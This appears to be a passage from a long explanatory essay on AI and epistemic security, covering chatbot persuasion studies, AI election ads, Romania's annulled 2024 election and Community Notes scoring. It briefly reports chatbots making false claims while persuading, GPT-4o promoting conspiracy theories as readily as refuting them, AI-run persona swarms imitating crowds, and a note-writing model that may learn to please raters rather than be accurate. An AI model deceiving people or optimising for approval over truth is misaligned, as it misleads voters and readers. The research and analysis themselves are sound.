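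The inaccuracies seem to be a by-product. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. David Rand, who worked on the 2024 study and both of the 2025 ones, said in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that "it's not like lies are more compelling than truth". His explanation is that a chatbot that has to keep producing facts eventually runs out of good ones. Lin and colleagues also found that models supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries.

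Participants in the 2026 experiments were bad at noticing inaccurate claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated with how strongly people felt that the persuader had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match). Inaccurate claims were as strongly associated with the feeling of having learned a lot as accurate ones were.

### What a persuasion score leaves out

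A chatbot's persuasiveness does not by itself measure the threat it poses to epistemic security. The conversations that reduced conspiracy beliefs were persuasive too. And many of the 707 political issues were about what a government should do, so a ten-point shift in someone's opinion does not necessarily make it more or less accurate.

A better measure would compare how persuasive a chatbot is when it argues for true claims and when it argues for false ones. Suppose people discuss 1,000 claims with chatbots that support every claim, and 200 of the claims are false.

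| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of convincing someone of a true claim | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of convincing someone of a false claim | 50% | 10% |
| New true beliefs | 400 | 400 |
| New false beliefs | 100 | 20 |
| Share of new beliefs that are false | 20% | about 5% |

Chatbot A convinces people 50% of the time overall and Chatbot B 42% of the time, so they would score similarly on a persuasion test. But being convinced by B is some evidence that a claim is true, while being convinced by A is not, because the claims people accept from A are false as often as the claims it argues for.

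On this measure, the January 2026 study is more worrying than any of the larger persuasion scores, because GPT-4o promoted conspiracy theories about as well as it refuted them. The study also suggests a remedy, since GPT-4o was better at refuting the theories than promoting them when it was instructed to use only accurate information. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that accuracy will depend less on audiences than on the people who build and deploy the models. That is probably right for commercial chatbots, but an adversary running its own model will not instruct it to be accurate.

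### The liar's dividend

People can also mistakenly reject something true. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the phrase "liar's dividend" for the benefit a dishonest person gets when the public knows convincing fakes exist. For example, a politician caught on camera can say the recording is a deepfake.

Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested whether politicians benefit from falsely calling real scandals misinformation in *The Liar's Dividend*, published in the *American Political Science Review*. In five survey experiments, more than 15,000 American adults read or watched reports of real scandals involving politicians. Some then read an invented response in which the politician falsely called the story misinformation. One version cast doubt on whether anyone could know what had happened, and another urged supporters to rally against the politician's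 opponents. Other participants read an apology or no response at all.

When people had read about the scandal, both kinds of false denial increased support for the politician, including among people outside the politician's party, and worked better than apologising or staying silent. When people had seen a video, the denials mostly failed. The denials did not reduce trust in the media in general, so the damage seems to have been limited to that story.

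The difference between text and video makes sense, because a reader has to take a reporter's word for what happened, while a viewer can see it. But that advantage depends on people thinking that video is hard to fake, and these experiments took place before realistic AI video was widely available. A viewer who thinks that one political clip in three is fabricated has much more reason to accept a politician's denial, even of a genuine clip, than a viewer who thinks it is one in a hundred. Repeating the video experiments now would show whether video still protects against false denials.

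Politicians already dismiss genuine footage as fake. PolitiFact reports that during the 2024 campaign Trump falsely claimed that a montage of his gaffes and a crowd of Harris supporters were AI-generated. Nobody has measured whether these claims won him any votes. Nate Persily of Stanford, quoted in Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026), thinks that Americans were already losing faith in elite institutions to tell them what is true and that AI makes this worse. Provenance records could help a broadcaster defend a genuine video, but a viewer who distrusts the broadcaster may also distrust its signature.

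### The sceptics' case

In all these experiments, the researchers made sure people received the message, but outside a laboratory, most people never see most falsehoods. Ceren Budak, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues argued in *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (2024) that the average person sees little false and inflammatory content, and that most of it reaches a small fringe who already want it. During the 2016 American election, for example, 1% of the Twitter users in one study accounted for 80% of exposures to fake news sources.

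In *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025), Felix Simon and Sacha Altay concluded that AI did not have the effect on the 2024 elections that many people had feared. They argued that people who want false stories could already find plenty before AI, so a larger supply changes little. They also pointed out that voters have firm loyalties, campaigns compete for very little attention, and even expensive professional advertising has small effects.

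Suppose a campaign in a country with ten million voters gets 1% of them to have a long conversation with its chatbot, and 3% of those people switch sides. Those 3,000 voters would change the gap between the candidates by 6,000 votes, or 0.06% of the electorate. That would matter only in an extremely close election.

One weakness in the case is that a small group can do a lot of harm. The people who rioted after Southport were a tiny share of those who saw the false name. Budak and colleagues accept this, and want researchers to study the most exposed people and to look harder at countries outside North America and Western Europe. Another weakness is that low estimates of exposure usually count only content that is plainly false or comes from disreputable sites. Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand estimated in 2024 that Facebook posts that discouraged vaccination but had not been flagged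 as false by fact-checkers reduced Americans' willingness to be vaccinated 46 times as much as flagged posts did. Each flagged post did more harm to those who saw it, but far more people saw the unflagged posts.

Chatbots may also weaken the argument about exposure, because people seek them out. Hackenburg and colleagues agree that exposure can matter more than persuasiveness, and that few people outside a paid survey will argue with a campaign's chatbot for 14 minutes. But they note that hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. If four million of the imaginary country's voters asked a popular chatbot about the election, and a slight bias in its answers made 0.5% of them switch in the same direction, the gap would change by 40,000 votes, nearly seven times the effect of the campaign's much more persuasive chatbot.

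### AI in the elections of 2024 and 2026

The 2024 American election mostly supported the sceptics' view. PolitiFact found some AI-made images and videos, but many of the most widely shared fakes were "cheap fakes", genuine recordings deceptively edited without AI.

By 2026 campaigns were using AI openly. The Wesleyan Media Project, an academic group that tracks American political advertising, identifies AI-made advertisements through news reports, disclaimers and its own staff's checks for signs of AI. It had found less than $50,000 of spending on them in the 2024 cycle. Its *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026) gave the project's first count for the midterms, and its *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) updated that count. *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) reports the October figures. *Political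 campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) gives the last total and credits the journalism institute Poynter.

| Count published in 2026 | AI-made advertisements | Spending on them | Share of advertisements with no AI disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | 33 | about $20 million | not given |
| 4 September | 164 | just under $80 million | 69% |
| October | 220 | more than $137 million | 73% |
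| 12 November | not given | $187 million | not given |

These are minimum figures, because AI is often hard to spot and no federal rule requires campaigns to disclose it. They also don't show how many advertisements were deceptive, because the Wesleyan list includes advertisements that used AI for some of the visuals as well as deepfakes of candidates. Total spending was still far larger. By late May, the project had counted nearly $2 billion of spending on congressional and gubernatorial races, about a hundred times the AI total.

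Some of the advertisements were plainly meant to attribute invented statements to an opponent. In one, a lifelike imitation of James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, says that "Jesus Christ was a radical feminist". PolitiFact explains that the events in it never happened and that a group called Citizens for Sanity posted six AI-generated videos mocking him within several days. In a survey by a political consultants' foundation, 95% of likely voters thought it unacceptable to make an AI video of an opponent saying something the opponent had never said.

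*AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026) reports that Republicans, whose side paid for most of the AI advertisements, suffered losses at every level. Talarico, whom it describes as one of the most deepfaked candidates of the election, won. These results make it hard to believe that the advertisements had a large effect, but they don't rule out a smaller one, because Republicans might have lost by more without them, and campaigns tend to spend most where they are in trouble. To measure the effect, a campaign would have to show its AI advertisements in some randomly chosen areas and not in others, then compare the votes.

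Javaid's broadcast report, *Postmortem of AI ads* (2026), says that data collected during the campaign will help companies aim future advertisements at very specific audiences. Such targeting may not achieve much, since personal information added little to a chatbot's persuasiveness in the British experiments.

AI may also influence voters more through search summaries and chatbot answers than through advertisements. *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, reports that only 1% of respondents to a consultants' survey regarded AI as their most credible source of election information. But one in five planned to use it to look into a race, and about two in five had already received election details in an AI search summary. Unlike advertisements, these tools reach people who are already looking for information, and the summaries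 have all the faults that audits have found in chatbots' answers about news. No study has yet estimated the summaries' effect on votes.

### Artificial crowds

The experiments all involve one persuader, but an adversary could use AI to imitate a crowd. In January 2026 *Science* published *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, by Daniel Thilo Schroeder, Meeyoung Cha and 20 other researchers, including David Rand and the Nobel laureate Maria Ressa. The paper warns of networks of AI-controlled personas that each keep a consistent identity and memory, join real communities, and adjust their writing to how people respond. Older bots could often be detected because they posted the same text, but these personas could agree with one another in different words, from accounts with different histories, with very little human supervision.

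Such a crowd would not need good arguments, because people treat what others seem to think as evidence. If 300 of the 400 accounts in a town's online group appear to oppose a new flood wall, a resident may reasonably suspect that something is wrong with it. But if one operator runs 250 of those 300 accounts, the real residents are 100 in favour and 50 against. The resident has misjudged the town's opinion, even if no post contains anything false. The fake majority can also keep residents who disagree with it quiet, as in the governor's town, which makes it look even larger.

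The published evidence shows only parts of this. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and covert operations already use AI to hold two-way text conversations with voters, and studies finding that AI writes a growing share of social media posts. Many real people use chatbots to express their own opinions, though, so a post written with AI doesn't necessarily come from a fake person. In the Iranian operation behind the seven invented journalists, people directed the personas, so it was far from a case of hundreds of personas running themselves.

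Known cases are a poor guide to how common such networks are, because investigators mostly catch operators who make mistakes, such as connecting from the wrong country. The *Science* paper recommends looking for accounts whose behaviour is too closely coordinated to be chance, and setting up independent observatories to share the evidence. Looking for coordination is better than looking for falsehood because nobody has to rule on whether an opinion is true. But software that detects coordination would also flag genuine campaigners, such as fifty residents who agree in a group chat to post about the flood wall on the same evening. Investigators would therefore also need a way to check that there is a person behind each account without making everyone give up their anonymity.

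## Romania's annulled presidential election

In December 2024 Romania's Constitutional Court annulled a presidential election two days before the runoff, partly because it concluded that hidden promotion on TikTok had manipulated voters. A recount had already confirmed the vote count, so the judges objected to how voters had formed their opinions, not to the count. They had to decide within days, long before anyone could measure the promotion's effect.

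### From the first round to the rerun

Romanians voted in the first round on 24 November 2024. Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent, had averaged about 5% in the polls, according to the Polish research institute OSW (2024). He came first with 22.94%, or more than two million votes. Elena Lasconi, a liberal, finished second with about 19.2%, only about 2,700 votes ahead of the prime minister, Marcel Ciolacu, who therefore missed the runoff set for 8 December.

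Two losing candidates asked the Constitutional Court to annul the round. One alleged fraud involving Lasconi's votes, and on 28 November the court ordered officials to recount every ballot (Romania Insider, *Romania’s Constitutional Court issues unprecedented ruling to recount all votes*, 2024). The Supreme Council of National Defence met the same day and announced signs of cyberattacks meant to influence the election. It also said that one candidate, widely understood to be Georgescu, had received preferential treatment on TikTok, where his videos lacked the labels that electoral rules required.

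The court confirmed the results on 2 December. Two days later President Klaus Iohannis declassified intelligence notes from the council's meeting, and on 6 December the court, acting on its own initiative, unanimously annulled the whole election. The European Court of Human Rights' *Călin Georgescu against Romania* (2025) summarises the Romanian court's reasons. The Romanian judges held that unlabelled material had misled voters, that one candidate's non-transparent use of digital technologies and AI had put the others at a disadvantage, and that he had declared no campaign spending, which the intelligence notes contradicted. They ordered a new election and kept Iohannis in office until a successor was elected, although his term was due to end on 21 December.

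The ruling did not bar Georgescu from standing again. *Constitutional Court Nullifies Romania’s Presidential Election* (Pieńkowski, 2024) explained that every candidate had to register again with at least 200,000 signatures. But in March 2025 the Central Electoral Bureau rejected his new candidacy, relying largely on the annulment, and the Constitutional Court upheld its decision. Prosecutors had opened a criminal investigation by then, but no court had convicted him of anything.

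George Simion, another far-right politician and a critic of the annulment, won the first round of the new election on 4 May with 41%. In the runoff on 18 May, Nicușor Dan, the mayor of Bucharest, beat him with 53.6%.

### What investigators have established

The authorities made several allegations, and the evidence for some is much stronger than for others. The table lists them from best supported to least.

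| Allegation | Public evidence | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Undeclared money paid for the campaign | Georgescu declared no spending. The notes described about $381,000 in payments from one TikTok user to accounts that promoted him | Strong evidence that somebody paid, but no verdict on what he knew |
| Coordinated accounts supported him | The notes described about 25,000 accounts that became very active in the last two weeks. TikTok removed six covert networks aimed at Romanians in 2024 | Covert networks existed, but their effect is unknown |
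| Hackers attacked election systems | The notes counted more than 85,000 attempts | No sign that any attempt changed the count |
| TikTok gave him preferential treatment | The defence council said so, and TikTok denied it | The European Commission is still investigating |
| Russia directed the campaign | The notes pointed to similarities with Russian operations elsewhere | No public proof |

The declaration of zero spending is the fact hardest for Georgescu to explain. JURIST's *Romania prosecutors launch criminal case against former presidential candidate Călin Georgescu* (2025) reports that prosecutors were examining it because of his widespread promotion on social media. If supporters paid influencers without telling him, his declaration could be honest and the election still unfair. Romanian journalists reported in December 2024 that the tax authority had traced the funding of one influencer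 campaign to the National Liberal Party, which had its own candidate. The party denied intending to help Georgescu.

The claim that TikTok gave Georgescu "preferential treatment" could mean that staff deliberately favoured him, that the software recommended his videos because fake accounts were watching and sharing them, or that his videos escaped limits on political content because nobody had labelled them. In December 2024 the European Commission opened formal proceedings against TikTok under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, over its alleged failure to limit interference in the election. The Commission does not have to show that anyone at the company wanted Georgescu to win.

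The Commission has spent almost two years investigating material that the Constitutional Court had two days to judge, and it has not reached a conclusion on the election. *TikTok riscă amenzi de până la 6% din cifra de afaceri* (Agerpres, 2026) reports that Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said in October 2026 that it was requesting a considerable amount of evidence from TikTok, and that other European elections were adding to the case. The maximum fine is 6% of the company's worldwide turnover. *UE acuză TikTok că încalcă regulile europene cu efectul „vizuină de iepure”* (Sîrbu, 2026) reports that EU regulators accused TikTok in November of breaking the rules through a "rabbit hole" effect. That accusation doesn't settle whether TikTok's software favoured one candidate in 2024.

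The alleged link to Moscow is the least well-supported part of the case. Gabriel Elefteriu of the Council on Geostrategy, a British think tank, told Brussels Signal (2025) that the declassified documents offered "no concrete evidence of Russian interference". Later reports do suggest that Russians took an interest in people around Georgescu. Horațiu Potra, a former mercenary who ran his security, was in Dubai when Romania sought his return in 2025, and Romania Insider's *Romanian mercenary Horaţiu Potra remains in preventive detention* cites a report that operatives with Kremlin ties tried to prevent his return. An attempt to protect Potra a year after the vote does not show that Russia ran a TikTok campaign before it.

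The main criminal trial may not settle the question either. Romania's High Court allowed it to go ahead in August 2026 (Dumitrescu, 2026, *Romania’s High Court clears trial of far-right ex-candidate Georgescu*), and it was still under way in November. Georgescu, Potra and 20 others face charges of acting against the constitutional order. One allegation is that Potra's group prepared to infiltrate protests after the annulment and provoke violence (Mares, 2026, *Călin Georgescu va fi judecat pe fond*). A conviction for that would establish a serious crime, but one that came too late to have influenced anyone's vote on 24 November.

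### How many votes would have mattered

The Constitutional Court's reasons, as the European Court summarises them, include no estimate of how many votes the campaign moved, but the results show how many it would have needed to move to change the outcome.

Georgescu finished about 350,000 votes ahead of Ciolacu, who came third. If the voters the campaign won over would otherwise have stayed at home or chosen minor candidates, the campaign put him in the runoff only if it won him at least that many votes, about one in six of his total. That is a lot for one social media campaign, though not impossible in a race with many candidates and weak party loyalties.

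Second place was far closer. If the campaign took just 2,800 more votes from Ciolacu than from Lasconi, it changed who faced Georgescu in the runoff. A judge would therefore need evidence of a large effect to find that manipulation put Georgescu through, but evidence of only a tiny one to find that it changed the pair of finalists. An effect that small is more plausible but practically impossible to demonstrate.

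Georgescu's rise from 5% in the polls to 23% at the ballot box doesn't measure the campaign's effect either. Polls can miss people who decide late or hide their preference. Some of his votes might also have gone to Diana Șoșoacă, another far-right politician, if the Constitutional Court hadn't invalidated her candidacy in October. Pieńkowski notes that her backers then supported Georgescu. View counts wouldn't help much, since many viewers would have been fake, already loyal or just curious. A researcher might get closer by comparing similar voters who did and did not use TikTok before the campaign began, but the two groups would probably differ in age and many other ways.

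### The Venice Commission's standard of proof

Courts have annulled elections before, usually over countable faults. In 2016 Austria's Constitutional Court annulled a presidential runoff because of irregularities in handling postal votes, though there was no evidence of deliberate fraud. The irregularities affected about 78,000 votes and the winner's margin was about 31,000, so the court could conclude that the result could have been different. It didn't need to know how voters had been persuaded.

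After the Romanian ruling, the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe asked the Venice Commission, the Council's advisory body on constitutional law, when a court may annul an election. The Venice Commission's *Urgent Report on the Cancellation of Election Results by Constitutional Courts* (2025) answered in general terms and expressly declined to judge the Romanian case. It set two main conditions. A court must have clearly established facts that prove significant irregularities, and those irregularities must be serious enough that they may have influenced the outcome. The Commission thought requiring proof of an actual effect would be too strict, but it wanted "genuine and objective doubts" about the result.

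This standard requires more than suspicion but less than proof, and some countries are stricter. The Commission lists Romania and Norway among those that seem to require a court to find that irregularities more likely than not affected the result.

The Commission also limited what may count as an irregularity. Hidden sponsorship and undeclared funding can qualify, but candidates' political statements are usually protected speech, even when opponents call them disinformation, and success on social media breaks no rule. On this approach, a court should not annul an election because voters believed false claims, but it may do so if someone unlawfully concealed who was paying to spread them. This seems the right limit for epistemic security, because judges can examine payments and labels without ruling on which political beliefs are true.

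The Romanian court based much of its decision on money and labelling, which are suitable grounds. It is also easy to accept that these could have affected the result, because the contest for second place was so close. But the decision is weaker under Romania's apparently stricter test, because the court gave no estimate showing that an effect was probable.

The court's procedure is a bigger weakness. A court that acts without a complaint has to explain what evidence convinced it that the outcome may have been affected, and the Venice Commission wanted the people who would lose from an annulment to be able to submit evidence and arguments. Georgescu complained that he had no chance to refute the accusations. The European Court rejected this complaint without deciding whether he was right, because the fair-trial guarantee he relied on covers civil rights and criminal charges, not the political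 right to stand for president. The Venice Commission also wanted any power to annul elections without a complaint to be exceptional and clearly regulated. The Romanian judges relied on a broad clause in the constitution and did not mention the article of the election law that details how candidates can seek an annulment.

According to the Venice Commission, a court must not rely solely on classified intelligence, because outsiders cannot verify it. Iohannis had declassified the notes, so the court arguably followed the letter of this rule. But the notes mainly contained the agencies' conclusions, which citizens could not check without the underlying account records and payment trails.

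The Romanian human rights group APADOR-CH goes further in its commentary *Venice Commission*, giving its own view that the annulment violated several democratic standards. Judging by the public record, the court had good reason to be concerned about the campaign but did not do enough to show that annulment was necessary.

### Whether the remedy did more harm

The best argument for the annulment is that voters had been deprived of information they needed to judge the candidate. People treat apparent popularity as evidence, and discount an advertisement when they know it is one. Voters who saw dozens of unlabelled videos praising Georgescu could not tell how much of that enthusiasm was paid for. Publishing the notes on 4 December gave them four days to reconsider before the runoff, but could not undo the choice of finalists. Waiting was also risky, because some countries do not allow courts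 to annul an election once the winner has taken office.

European Interest reported that Ciolacu called the annulment "the only correct solution". Lasconi called it "trampling on democracy". Both had a personal interest in the decision, since it gave Ciolacu another chance after he had been knocked out, and it cancelled a runoff that Lasconi might have won.

Critics could point out that the court validated the result and then reversed itself four days later. The president who had published the notes stayed in office because of the ruling they led to, and the candidate who had come first could not stand in the rerun. Each step has a legal explanation, but together they would look like strong confirmation to someone who already suspected the authorities of rigging politics. The day after the ruling, Verfassungsblog's *The Second Round that Wasn't* (2024) called the decision "extreme and deeply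 concerning".

The Venice Commission's principle that an annulment must do less harm than letting the result stand can be put as a simple calculation. Let p be the probability that manipulation changed the outcome, H the harm of electing someone who would otherwise have lost, and C the harm of cancelling the vote. Upholding the result has an expected cost of pH, so a court should annul only if

p > C/H.

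If the wrong president would be four times as harmful as a cancelled election, the court should cancel only if the probability that the election would produce the wrong president is above 25%. But the harm of cancelling depends on how the court behaves. If the court gives little evidence and so many people distrust its decision that this harm doubles, the threshold rises to 50%. Publishing good evidence therefore both supports the claim that manipulation occurred and makes cancelling less harmful, because more supporters of the candidate who loses out can see why the court did it.

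### Who won?

A country has to have a president, so it cannot leave an election undecided the way a journal can leave a question open after retracting a paper. An election settles who the president will be because people who disagree about much else expect one another to accept the count. Farrell and Schneier call this shared agreement on how power changes hands common political knowledge. The Venice Commission similarly says that "voters must trust that their vote is final".

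The annulment voided the first-round result without establishing who had won. The court did not find that Georgescu would have lost, and the rerun could not show whether he would have, because he was not on the ballot. In Austria's rerun in December 2016, the same two candidates stood and the same man won, so supporters of both could see the result once the fault was removed. Georgescu's supporters could go on believing that he had won in November 2024 and would have won again, since no vote had shown otherwise.

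The annulment also made the next result easier to question. Simion conceded to Dan on election night in May 2025, then asked the Constitutional Court to annul the runoff, alleging foreign interference. The judges unanimously refused, and Dan took office. Losing candidates could always make such requests, but after December 2024 they could cite a precedent in which the court had annulled a result it had already confirmed.

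The damage to trust is hard to measure because the annulment came only twelve days after the first round and two days after the intelligence notes. A survey taken the following month would have measured reactions to the campaign, the notes and the ruling all at once. A fall in trust could mean that people feared Russian interference, resented the judges, or both. To tell these apart, researchers would have to ask people separately whether they trusted the count, the campaign and the court, and compare the answers of Georgescu's voters with everyone else's before and after 6 December.

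Turnout roughly indicates that Romanians did not give up on voting. It was about 53% in the first rounds of both November 2024 and May 2025, and about 65% in the May runoff. But people can vote in large numbers because they are angry with the system, and Simion's first-round share rose from about 14% to 41% once Georgescu was off the ballot.

The dispute has outlasted the election. Capital's *Călin Georgescu rămâne în arest preventiv încă 30 de zile* (2026) reports that Simion called for protests and spoke of dictatorship when a Bucharest court extended Georgescu's detention by 30 days in October 2026. Ciobanu's *Curtea de Apel București judecă acum contestația DIICOT* (2026) reports that in November prosecutors challenged a court's order to release him from pre-trial detention in a case of alleged fraud involving €1.1 million. Regnier told Romanian journalists that the European Commission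 did not care who won elections, but said in the same answer that it would of course prefer a European party. That stated preference is likely to strengthen existing suspicions that Brussels wanted Georgescu gone.

Acting earlier would have avoided much of this. The Venice Commission wants authorities to resolve complaints about a campaign before voting begins, when they can order a label or remove a network without cancelling anyone's vote. Georgescu's unlabelled videos already broke the rules in November 2024. The Commission also recommends deciding in advance what should happen if an emergency comes too late for such measures. It cites Norway, where two thirds of parliament can order a new election if an extraordinary event has stopped a significant portion of the electorate from voting. That condition is narrow enough for the losing side to check, but it would not cover a campaign like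 Romania's, where people could vote freely and the dispute was over what had influenced them.

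## Community Notes: a system for judging posts collectively

Labels on Georgescu's videos could have warned Romanian voters about paid promotion, but officials would have had to decide which videos to label. Community Notes, which began in January 2021 as a pilot called Birdwatch, lets users of X (formerly Twitter) propose corrections to misleading posts without an official ruling. It protects the way people assess information by displaying a correction only when people who usually disagree with one another find it helpful.

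### From proposal to display

X accepts contributors only if they have actively used the site for at least six months, verified a phone number and followed its rules, according to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes* (2026). Contributors who see a misleading post can propose a note of up to 280 characters, which must link to a source. Other contributors then rate the note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful.

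A program recalculates every note's score from these ratings about once an hour. If a note passes, X holds it back briefly, usually for less than an hour, and then shows it to everyone beneath the post. X may stop showing it if later ratings are worse, but the note's status becomes permanent two weeks after it was written. A note that gets no clear verdict keeps the status "Needs More Ratings", and only contributors see it.

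Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who work on the system, write in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that users, not the platform or an AI, control which notes appear. Their description is accurate for any single note, but the company wrote the program that turns ratings into decisions and can change it.

### How the program scores a note

X publishes the code and the ratings, so outsiders can check how the scoring works. Its core is a formula that predicts how a particular contributor will rate a particular note:

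predicted rating = overall mean + rater's leniency + note's quality + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

A helpful rating counts as 1, a somewhat helpful one as 0.5 and an unhelpful one as 0. The program finds the values that bring its predictions closest to the actual ratings, with a penalty on large values so that a handful of ratings cannot produce an extreme score. Contributors who rate the same notes alike get similar viewpoint values. The resulting scale runs roughly from the political left to the right, although contributors don't enter their politics.

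The last term accounts for one-sided support. If the left likes a note and the right doesn't, a left-leaning viewpoint for the note explains the ratings, and its quality term can stay low. If both sides like it, no viewpoint explains the ratings, so its quality term has to be high. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) explains that even a large, unanimous coalition gives a note a low score if all its members are at one end of the scale. The quality term is roughly the extra approval the note would get from someone exactly in the middle.

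According to *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026), a note needs a quality score of at least 0.40 and a viewpoint score between −0.5 and 0.5 to appear. It also needs at least four helpful ratings from each side of the viewpoint scale and must pass several other checks. Since November 2025, a second model with its own threshold of 0.51 has been able to approve notes with fewer ratings.

Suppose somebody posts that the council flooded the lower town on purpose. Note A links to the river gauge's records, and Note B calls the post a smear by the council's opponents. Fifty contributors rate both notes. Forty have a viewpoint of −1 (left) and 10 have a viewpoint of +1 (right). For each contributor, the overall mean and the contributor's leniency add up to 0.2.

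| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| "Helpful" ratings from the 40 on the left | 32 | 40 |
| "Helpful" ratings from the 10 on the right | 8 | 0 |
| Average rating | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Quality, without the penalty | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Quality, with the penalty | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| Result | Shown | Hidden |

Without the penalty, a quality of 0.3 and a viewpoint of −0.5 fit Note B's ratings exactly, predicting 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 1 for the left and 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 0 for the right. With the penalty, another 40 approving raters on the left would raise the note's score only to 0.26.

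The penalty has about the same effect as nine extra ratings from neutral people who thought the note was nothing special. It matters most when a note has few real ratings. If only 25 people had rated Note A, in the same proportions, its score would be 0.39 and it would stay hidden.

### What a displayed note does

The best evidence on reposts comes from Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes Moderate Engagement With and Diffusion of False Information Online*. They tracked 40,074 posts from the spring of 2023 for which somebody had proposed a note. Notes appeared on 6,753 of them. For each of these, they built a "synthetic control", a weighted average of posts without a displayed note, chosen to match how the post had spread before its note appeared. They estimated the note's effect as the difference between the post and its control after that point.

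| | Change after the note appeared | Change over the post's whole life |
|---|---|---|
| Reposts | −45.7% | −11.4% |
| Likes | −43.5% | −13.0% |
| Replies | −22.9% | −7.3% |
| Views | −14.0% | −5.7% |

The columns differ because most of a post's spread happens before its note appears. The average post had 1,975 reposts with a note and would have had 2,230 without one. Those figures imply that about three quarters of the reposts had already happened when the note appeared. Posts whose notes succeeded may also have been more plainly false than the posts in the comparison group, which could make the notes look more effective than they are. As a check, the researchers repeated the analysis as if each note had appeared an hour early, and correctly found no effect during that hour. Yuwei Chuai and colleagues, whose work Miller and colleagues summarise, estimated a larger reduction in spread, of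 62%, and found that notes doubled the odds of an author deleting the post.

Displayed notes also seem to be accurate, at least about COVID-19 vaccines. In 2024, Matthew Allen and colleagues examined notes on the subject and found 97% of them entirely accurate. Contributors can cite an unusually large scientific literature on vaccines, so the figure may be lower for notes about a war or a budget.

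Estimates of the delay vary with what researchers count. Laprevotte gives an average of 26 hours between a post and its note. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a report from the R Street Institute, an American think tank, gives a median of about six hours for a note to get a verdict. A few very slow notes raise an average much more than a median. In July 2026 X's owner, Elon Musk, announced that the site would send people direct messages about posts that receive a note (Campbell 2026, *Elon Musk says X will DM you about posts*). Hutchinson (2026), in *X will DM users about Community Notes updates*, thought this appeared to duplicate an existing feature. A message can correct what a reader believes, but it arrives too late to prevent reposts made before the note appeared.

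### Most notes never appear

Several teams have counted how many proposed notes X displays. Selvam and colleagues cover the period up to January 2025, and Poynter (2024) counted notes from the three days before the American presidential election. Laprevotte and R Street cover later periods, and Laprevotte also gives the rate for Meta's own version of Community Notes.

| Notes proposed | Number | Share shown |
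|---|---|---|
| X, January 2021 to January 2025 | 1.85 million | 7.9% |
| X, three days before the 2024 election | about 15,000 | under 6% |
| X, September 2025 to March 2026, by people | not given | 8.9% |
| X, September 2025 to March 2026, by AI | 31,464 | 18.0% |
| X, November 2025 to August 2026 | 857,256 | 10.7% |
| Meta | not given | 6% |

Most hidden notes are undecided. Of the notes written before January 2025, contributors had rejected only 4.0%, while 88.1% still needed more ratings. Miller and colleagues found that more than half of the undecided notes in June 2026 had fewer than the ten ratings a note needs in practice to be displayed. Laprevotte looked at 529,847 undecided notes that had failed only on quality and found that a third would have passed if more people had rated them the same way.

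Many proposed notes are bad or unnecessary, so a low display rate isn't a fault in itself. Uncorrected false posts are more worrying. The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026) reports that NewsGuard examined false posts about the November midterms and found that 93.1% of them, including some that Musk had shared, had no note. NewsGuard sells its own reliability ratings and chose the posts, so another selection might give a different figure. Poynter's count suggests that volunteers' interests partly explain the gap, because only about 13% of the notes in those last days of the 2024 campaign concerned the election.

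Laprevotte proposes releasing more notes by displaying a note once its support is stronger, on eight measures, than that of at least five notes X has already shown. In a test on past data, this method added 35,945 notes. For notes that X also showed, it gave approval a median of 0.9 hours sooner. Contributors whom X had randomly asked to rate notes found 86% of the additions helpful, compared with 91% of the notes X selected. The change would make it harder for a coordinated group to suppress a good note but easier to promote a bad one.

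### Notes written by AI

Since September 2025, X has let outside developers run AI programs that propose notes. People still do all the rating that decides which notes X shows. A year later, the number of notes displayed each day had risen by 86%, and much of the increase came from the company's own program, the Community Writer. In June 2026, it wrote 41% of proposed notes and 52% of displayed ones.

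The most careful comparison is Li and Bakker's *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026). It compared 1,614 notes that their AI writer posted between November 2025 and January 2026 with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings. X displayed 13% of the AI notes and 18% of the human notes. But X let AI writers see a post only after enough users had flagged it, so the AI notes usually came later and attracted fewer ratings. In individual ratings, neutral and left-leaning raters scored AI notes about 0.10 higher than human notes on the 0-to-1 scale, while right-leaning raters scored them about 0.01 higher. When Li and Bakker rescored the notes using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes still did slightly better.

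These results show that contributors like AI notes, but a check of the notes' accuracy would be stronger evidence. The company trained one of the Community Writer's models on what contributors had previously found helpful. A model trained this way will learn to be accurate only where raters notice errors, and people in the persuasion experiments were bad at noticing them. A single writer that produces half of the displayed notes can also repeat one mistake across thousands of posts. Miller and colleagues built in checks, including one that compares a note's sources with the images in the post, and published the software.

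### Agreement is not truth

The formula doesn't measure whether a note is true. If both political camps wrongly blame a dam for a flood, a note that blames the dam can get a high score. Agreement across viewpoints is still evidence that a note is true, and that evidence is stronger when the two sides' mistakes are more independent.

Suppose that contributors propose equal numbers of accurate and inaccurate notes, and that an accurate note convinces each side 60% of the time and an inaccurate one 20% of the time.

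| Rule for display | Accurate notes shown | Inaccurate notes shown | Accuracy of what readers see |
|---|---|---|---|
| One side approves | 60% | 20% | 75% |
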